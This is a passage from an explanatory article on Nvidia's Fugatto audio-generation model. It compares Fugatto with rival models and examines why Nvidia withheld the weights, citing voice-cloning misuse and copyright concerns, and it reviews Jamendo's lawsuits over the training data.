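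FAD scores from different papers are often not comparable because the test recordings and settings vary, so these figures do not mean that Fugatto, at 1.36, was better than both. GenAU-L itself, for example, scores 2.07 in the UniSonate paper.

*TORUS* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, testing five open generalist models against a set of specialists. Listeners ranked the specialists first for speech but clearly preferred the generalists for music. Across all types of audio, they favoured the generalist Audio-Omni in 54 percent of comparisons and the specialists in 47 percent. The study had only seven listeners, and their judgements often differed. It did not include Fugatto because it covered only open models.

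Developers have also made progress on combining speech with other sounds. Fugatto needed ComposableART for this because its training data had no examples of the two tasks together. *Unified Synthesis of Compositional Speech and Sound from Free-Form Text Prompts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PlanAudio, a model trained instead on 372,000 recordings that contain both. PlanAudio takes a single ordinary sentence, plans the order of events, and then generates the audio. Its sounds were closer to real recordings than those of the older VoiceLDM, but its word error rate was 30 percent, compared with 13 percent for the best version of VoiceLDM.

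The Fugatto team had planned to move to stereo sound. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents models that work on a compressed representation of stereo sound at 44.1 kHz, twice Fugatto's sampling rate. The larger models can generate more than six minutes of instrumental music or sound effects in under two seconds on a data-centre chip, but none of the models generates speech. Stability AI released the weights of the small and medium versions.

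Editing a recording from a plain request remains difficult. AuK, an open model for generating and editing speech, was trained on 1.95 million hours of material, about 39 times the 50,000-hour minimum the Fugatto team gave for its own dataset. *AuK Technical Report* (2026) reports leading results in copying unfamiliar voices and in general editing. But its developers say that the model's understanding of unrestricted editing requests is still incomplete, and that it works better when another component identifies the task and rewrites the prompt.

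## Why Nvidia held the model back, and how outsiders responded

Nvidia's public explanation for holding Fugatto back comes from a few remarks that Bryan Catanzaro made to Reuters. He said that any generative technology carries risks because people might use it to make "things that we would prefer they don't". Nvidia was therefore being cautious and had no immediate plans to release the model. Reuters added that the company was still debating whether and how to release it.

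In his quoted remarks, Catanzaro doesn't specify what people might make. Reuters itself gave two examples, misinformation and copyright infringement, which it described as problems that generative AI developers in general had yet to solve.

The stated reason is too broad to explain the decision by itself. It applies to every generative model, yet Nvidia often publishes its models. Nvidia later announced that it had put more than 650 open models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Something about Fugatto presumably worried the company more than usual.

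Voice cloning is the most likely reason Nvidia held the model back. Fugatto can speak a user's text in the voice of anyone whose recording the user supplies. Reuters mentioned the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had accused OpenAI of imitating her voice. In Nvidia's publicity, Kerris suggested a language course taught in a relative's voice. The same feature would let a fraudster fake a call from that relative. Kerris did not mention consent, misuse or the decision to withhold the model.

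### What Nvidia published and what it withheld

Nvidia published a good deal about how Fugatto works, including the equations for combining instructions, many of the training settings, a list of datasets and a page of samples. Valle and colleagues hoped other researchers would "replicate and adapt these techniques for their own models".

Nvidia withheld the weights and did not offer a public service that ran the model. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. With an online service, the developer keeps the weights and can refuse requests, mark the output as artificial and close abusers' accounts.

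A service would have needed safeguards, but the paper's description of the method includes none, such as a watermark (a hidden signal that identifies generated audio) or a filter to stop users from copying a voice without permission. This may have been a practical reason to wait.

The researchers had also promised to share captions, instructions and code. Nvidia's publication page links only to the samples, the paper and its entry on a peer-review site, and the sample page has no link to code either.

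Withholding the model still served a purpose even though Nvidia published the method. A well-funded laboratory could build something similar from the paper, but it would need to gather the data, run dozens of data-centre chips and work out the settings that the paper omits. Few of the many fraudsters who could run a finished model could build one this way.

### What the press made of it

Most of the coverage was about the strange sounds. MusicRadar's *Nvidia says its new AI tech can create sounds* agreed that the barking saxophone resembled a cross between a free jazz solo and an unhappy dog, but was unsure whether a musician would have any use for it. It called the operatic voice that Fugatto made from a piano melody impressive, "if a little lo-fi". The model's low sampling rate may partly explain the lo-fi quality.

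Gizmodo's *Nvidia Promises Never-Before-Heard Sounds With Its New AI Audio Generator* was less favorable, calling the phrase "a sound never heard before" silly because the model only draws on sounds in its training data. This objection is stronger against the slogan than against the research. The sample page makes the weaker claim that the sounds are unlikely to exist in the real world or in the training data, and a new combination of familiar sounds can still be new to a listener. Gizmodo also described some of Fugatto's abilities as ones "we haven't seen before" and expected the model to be bad news for foley artists, who make sound effects for films by hand.

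Gizmodo complained that Nvidia had not shared exact details of the training data, apparently overlooking the list in the paper. It also reported Nvidia's claim that an AI version of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, narrated the demonstration video. Gizmodo found the voice "obviously fake" and joked that if Fugatto had produced it, the model needed more work before anyone used it for a deepfake. The article did not discuss Nvidia's decision to withhold the model.

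Press reports conflicted on whether Fugatto was available. Verdict repeated that Nvidia had no immediate plans to release it. Firstpost's *NVIDIA takes on Google, OpenAI* said Nvidia had not yet disclosed any plans for public access, and MusicRadar wrote that the company had not said whether it intended to make the model available. Tom's Guide thought Nvidia would probably give it to partners. On the technology site Hackster, *NVIDIA Generates Soundscapes in Abundance with Its Fugatto Foundational Gen AI Model* opened by saying that Nvidia's researchers had "released" it.

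Nvidia's blog post probably caused some of this confusion. Kerris did not mention release, so a journalist who relied on the post would not have known about Catanzaro's remarks.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's new music generation model Fugatto creates 'never before heard sounds'* (2024) gave the decision more attention, although it too began by describing Nvidia as "releasing" a model. It attributed the delay to safety concerns and noted that Meta had also declined to give developers access to Movie Gen, a model that generates video and sound. SiliconANGLE slightly altered Reuters' report that Nvidia was still debating whether to release Fugatto at all, writing instead that the team was debating how to release it safely.

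SiliconANGLE suggested a second motive, writing that Nvidia was "no doubt mindful of potential copyright issues" because major record labels had sued the music-generation companies Suno and Uncharted Labs that June. SiliconANGLE offered no evidence that copyright had influenced Nvidia's decision, but Nvidia was later sued over Fugatto's training data.

### The dispute with Jamendo

Jamendo, a music platform that licenses the work of independent artists, created the MTG-Jamendo Dataset with researchers at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. The dataset contains more than 55,000 full tracks labeled by genre, instrument and mood. Nvidia's paper lists it among Fugatto's training sources, so the main dispute is over whether Nvidia had permission to use it.

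The dataset's documentation allows non-commercial research and requires Jamendo's written authorisation for anything else. However, the tracks and their labels have separate terms, as Music Business Worldwide's *Nvidia hit with US copyright suit* explains. Each artist chose a Creative Commons licence for their own tracks, a standard licence that lets other people reuse a work, sometimes only for non-commercial purposes. Jamendo released the curated labels under separate non-commercial terms.

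In March 2025 Jamendo said that public documents suggested "Nvidia's Non-Vocal Model" might have used Jamendo's music. By 1 July it was naming Fugatto and alleging that Nvidia had trained the model on 51,000 tracks. Jamendo had offered Nvidia a retroactive licence, but the two had not reached an agreement.

Jamendo then billed Nvidia about €16.1 million, or €289 for each of 55,600 tracks, according to IT之家's *英伟达被诉未经授权用数万首音乐训练AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the later American lawsuit. The higher track count corresponds to the whole dataset. Nvidia replied that the companies had never had a contractual relationship, Music Business Worldwide reports.

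Jamendo sued Nvidia's Belgian subsidiary over the bill, and Winamp Group (2025), Jamendo's parent company, reported a first hearing on 20 November 2025. The Ghent Enterprise Court rejected the subsidiary's procedural objections on 11 June 2026 and confirmed that it could hear the case. The court has not decided whether Nvidia owes anything. It has scheduled oral arguments for 24 June 2027, according to Winamp Group (2026).

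Jamendo also sued Nvidia in a federal court in California on 22 June 2026. *NVIDIA hit with 8th copyright suit* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted this as the eighth copyright case against the company over AI training. Jamendo withdrew the suit on 9 October and filed a new one three days later. Nvidia had not responded to the new complaint by 17 October, according to PayAuthors.

The new complaint names both Fugatto and Audio Flamingo, the model that wrote many of Fugatto's training captions. It has six counts:

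- two for copyright infringement
- two for breach of contract, covering the Creative Commons licence and the website's terms
- one for unjust enrichment
- one for unfair competition

Jamendo wants the court to stop the alleged infringement, order copies destroyed and award at least €17.8 million, which is roughly the original bill plus interest. Alternatively, it seeks statutory damages, which US law sets at up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

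Part of the copyright claim concerns the dataset as a compilation. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that facts cannot be copyrighted but an original selection or arrangement of them can be. Jamendo argues that its choice of tracks and labels meets this test. The new complaint also covers tracks for which Jamendo says it holds exclusive commercial rights, so the case does not depend on the compilation alone.

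Jamendo also objects to Nvidia's statement, in the anonymous version of the Fugatto paper, that the training data was "exclusively comprised of open source data". Anyone could download the Jamendo dataset, but the licence restricted what they could do with it.

As with Jamendo, the terms for the audio in AudioSet, one of Fugatto's largest sources, were uncertain. In *Stable Audio Open* (2024), researchers at Stability AI wrote that they knew of no disclosed licences for that audio.

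Withholding Fugatto could help Nvidia in court, where the company could argue that training an unreleased research model was not a commercial use. Jamendo could answer that Nvidia is a business and that its announcement promoted Fugatto to advertising agencies, game developers and music producers.

SiliconANGLE's suggestion that Jamendo's complaints influenced the decision is plausible, but the dates do little to support it. IT之家 reports that, according to the lawsuit, Jamendo discovered the unauthorised training in March 2024 and contacted Nvidia immediately. That was eight months before Nvidia presented Fugatto. But Jamendo said in a March 2025 statement that its community had alerted it at the end of 2024, around the time of the announcement or later. Even if the earlier date is correct, the first complaint was probably about another model, because Nvidia had not yet shown Fugatto to the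 public.

### The case for and against withholding

The best argument for caution is that Nvidia could release the weights later but could never take them back. Fugatto could imitate a stranger's voice from a short recording, and the team had described no safeguard against doing this without the person's consent. Holding the model back gave Nvidia time to develop one, or to see how people misused similar models.

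Fugatto could combine voice cloning with other abilities, but these added less to the danger than the list of features might suggest. A user could ask for a particular voice and then add traffic or rain behind it, which might make a fake recording more convincing, but ordinary editing software can also add background noise to a cloned voice. Fugatto was poor at changing the emotion in a recording, because the result no longer sounded much like the original speaker.

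The main argument against withholding Fugatto is that people could already clone voices without it. UniAudio's developers had released their code, and in the Fugatto team's own comparison, UniAudio copied voices more closely than Fugatto did. By 2026, the developers of the open speech model AuK were reporting leading results in copying unfamiliar voices. Keeping Fugatto private is unlikely to have stopped a determined fraudster.

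Nvidia had also sold voice technology. Uchiyama, in *NVIDIA Speech AI Breakthrough Enables Enterprises to Create Unique Voices*, presented Riva Custom Voice, a tool that builds a human-like voice from 30 minutes of audio. Another company post, *Speak Like a Native*, described Nvidia's win in a contest that judged generated speech partly on its similarity to the original speaker. Nvidia evidently did not object to copying voices, but Riva needed much more audio than Fugatto did. A business can record a willing actor for half an hour, but a fraudster would struggle to find that much clean speech from most private individuals.

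The availability of other cloning tools is not enough to justify releasing Fugatto. If every developer released its model because others had already done so, cloning tools would keep getting better and easier to use, even though each release made little difference on its own. A company may also reasonably refuse to supply a harmful tool that people can get elsewhere.

Withholding Fugatto also had drawbacks. Musicians could not use its harmless features, and outside researchers could not test Nvidia's claims about emergent abilities or check whether software for detecting fake audio would recognise the model's output.

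Nvidia might have avoided some of these drawbacks by releasing part of the system. Stability AI publicly released a narrower model, Stable Audio Open, which generates sounds other than speech. Its researchers trained it only on audio with Creative Commons licences, which reduced the copyright risk. Because the model cannot speak a user's text, it is of little use for impersonating someone on the phone.

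Nvidia could have considered releasing only the version that Fugatto's team had already trained on general sounds alone, though it would still have had to resolve any licensing problems in the training data. Catanzaro did not address this option in his remarks to Reuters.

Nvidia's caution was not unusual for a large company at the time. Reuters noted that OpenAI and Meta had not said when they would release their own models for generating audio or video.

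### Fugatto's status in 2026

Nvidia does not appear to have released Fugatto since then. An August 2026 copy of its publication page includes the abstract and author list but does not offer the model. The sample page has recordings but no weights to download and no way to enter a prompt.

Two other pages give a different impression, but neither is good evidence. TokenRing's *The Sonic Revolution* (2026), a syndicated article, claims that Fugatto had gone from a research project to a "cornerstone" of professional work by January 2026, but Nvidia's own pages on the model do not support this. A personal wiki on GitHub, *NVIDIA Fugatto*, cites "NVIDIA official documentation" but wrongly expands the model's name as "Foundational Generative Audio Transformer Through Orchestration".

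Nvidia's caution over Fugatto did not become a general rule against releasing models that can generate speech. The company has released other audio models, including Audex, the 2026 model from some of the same researchers, which has that ability.
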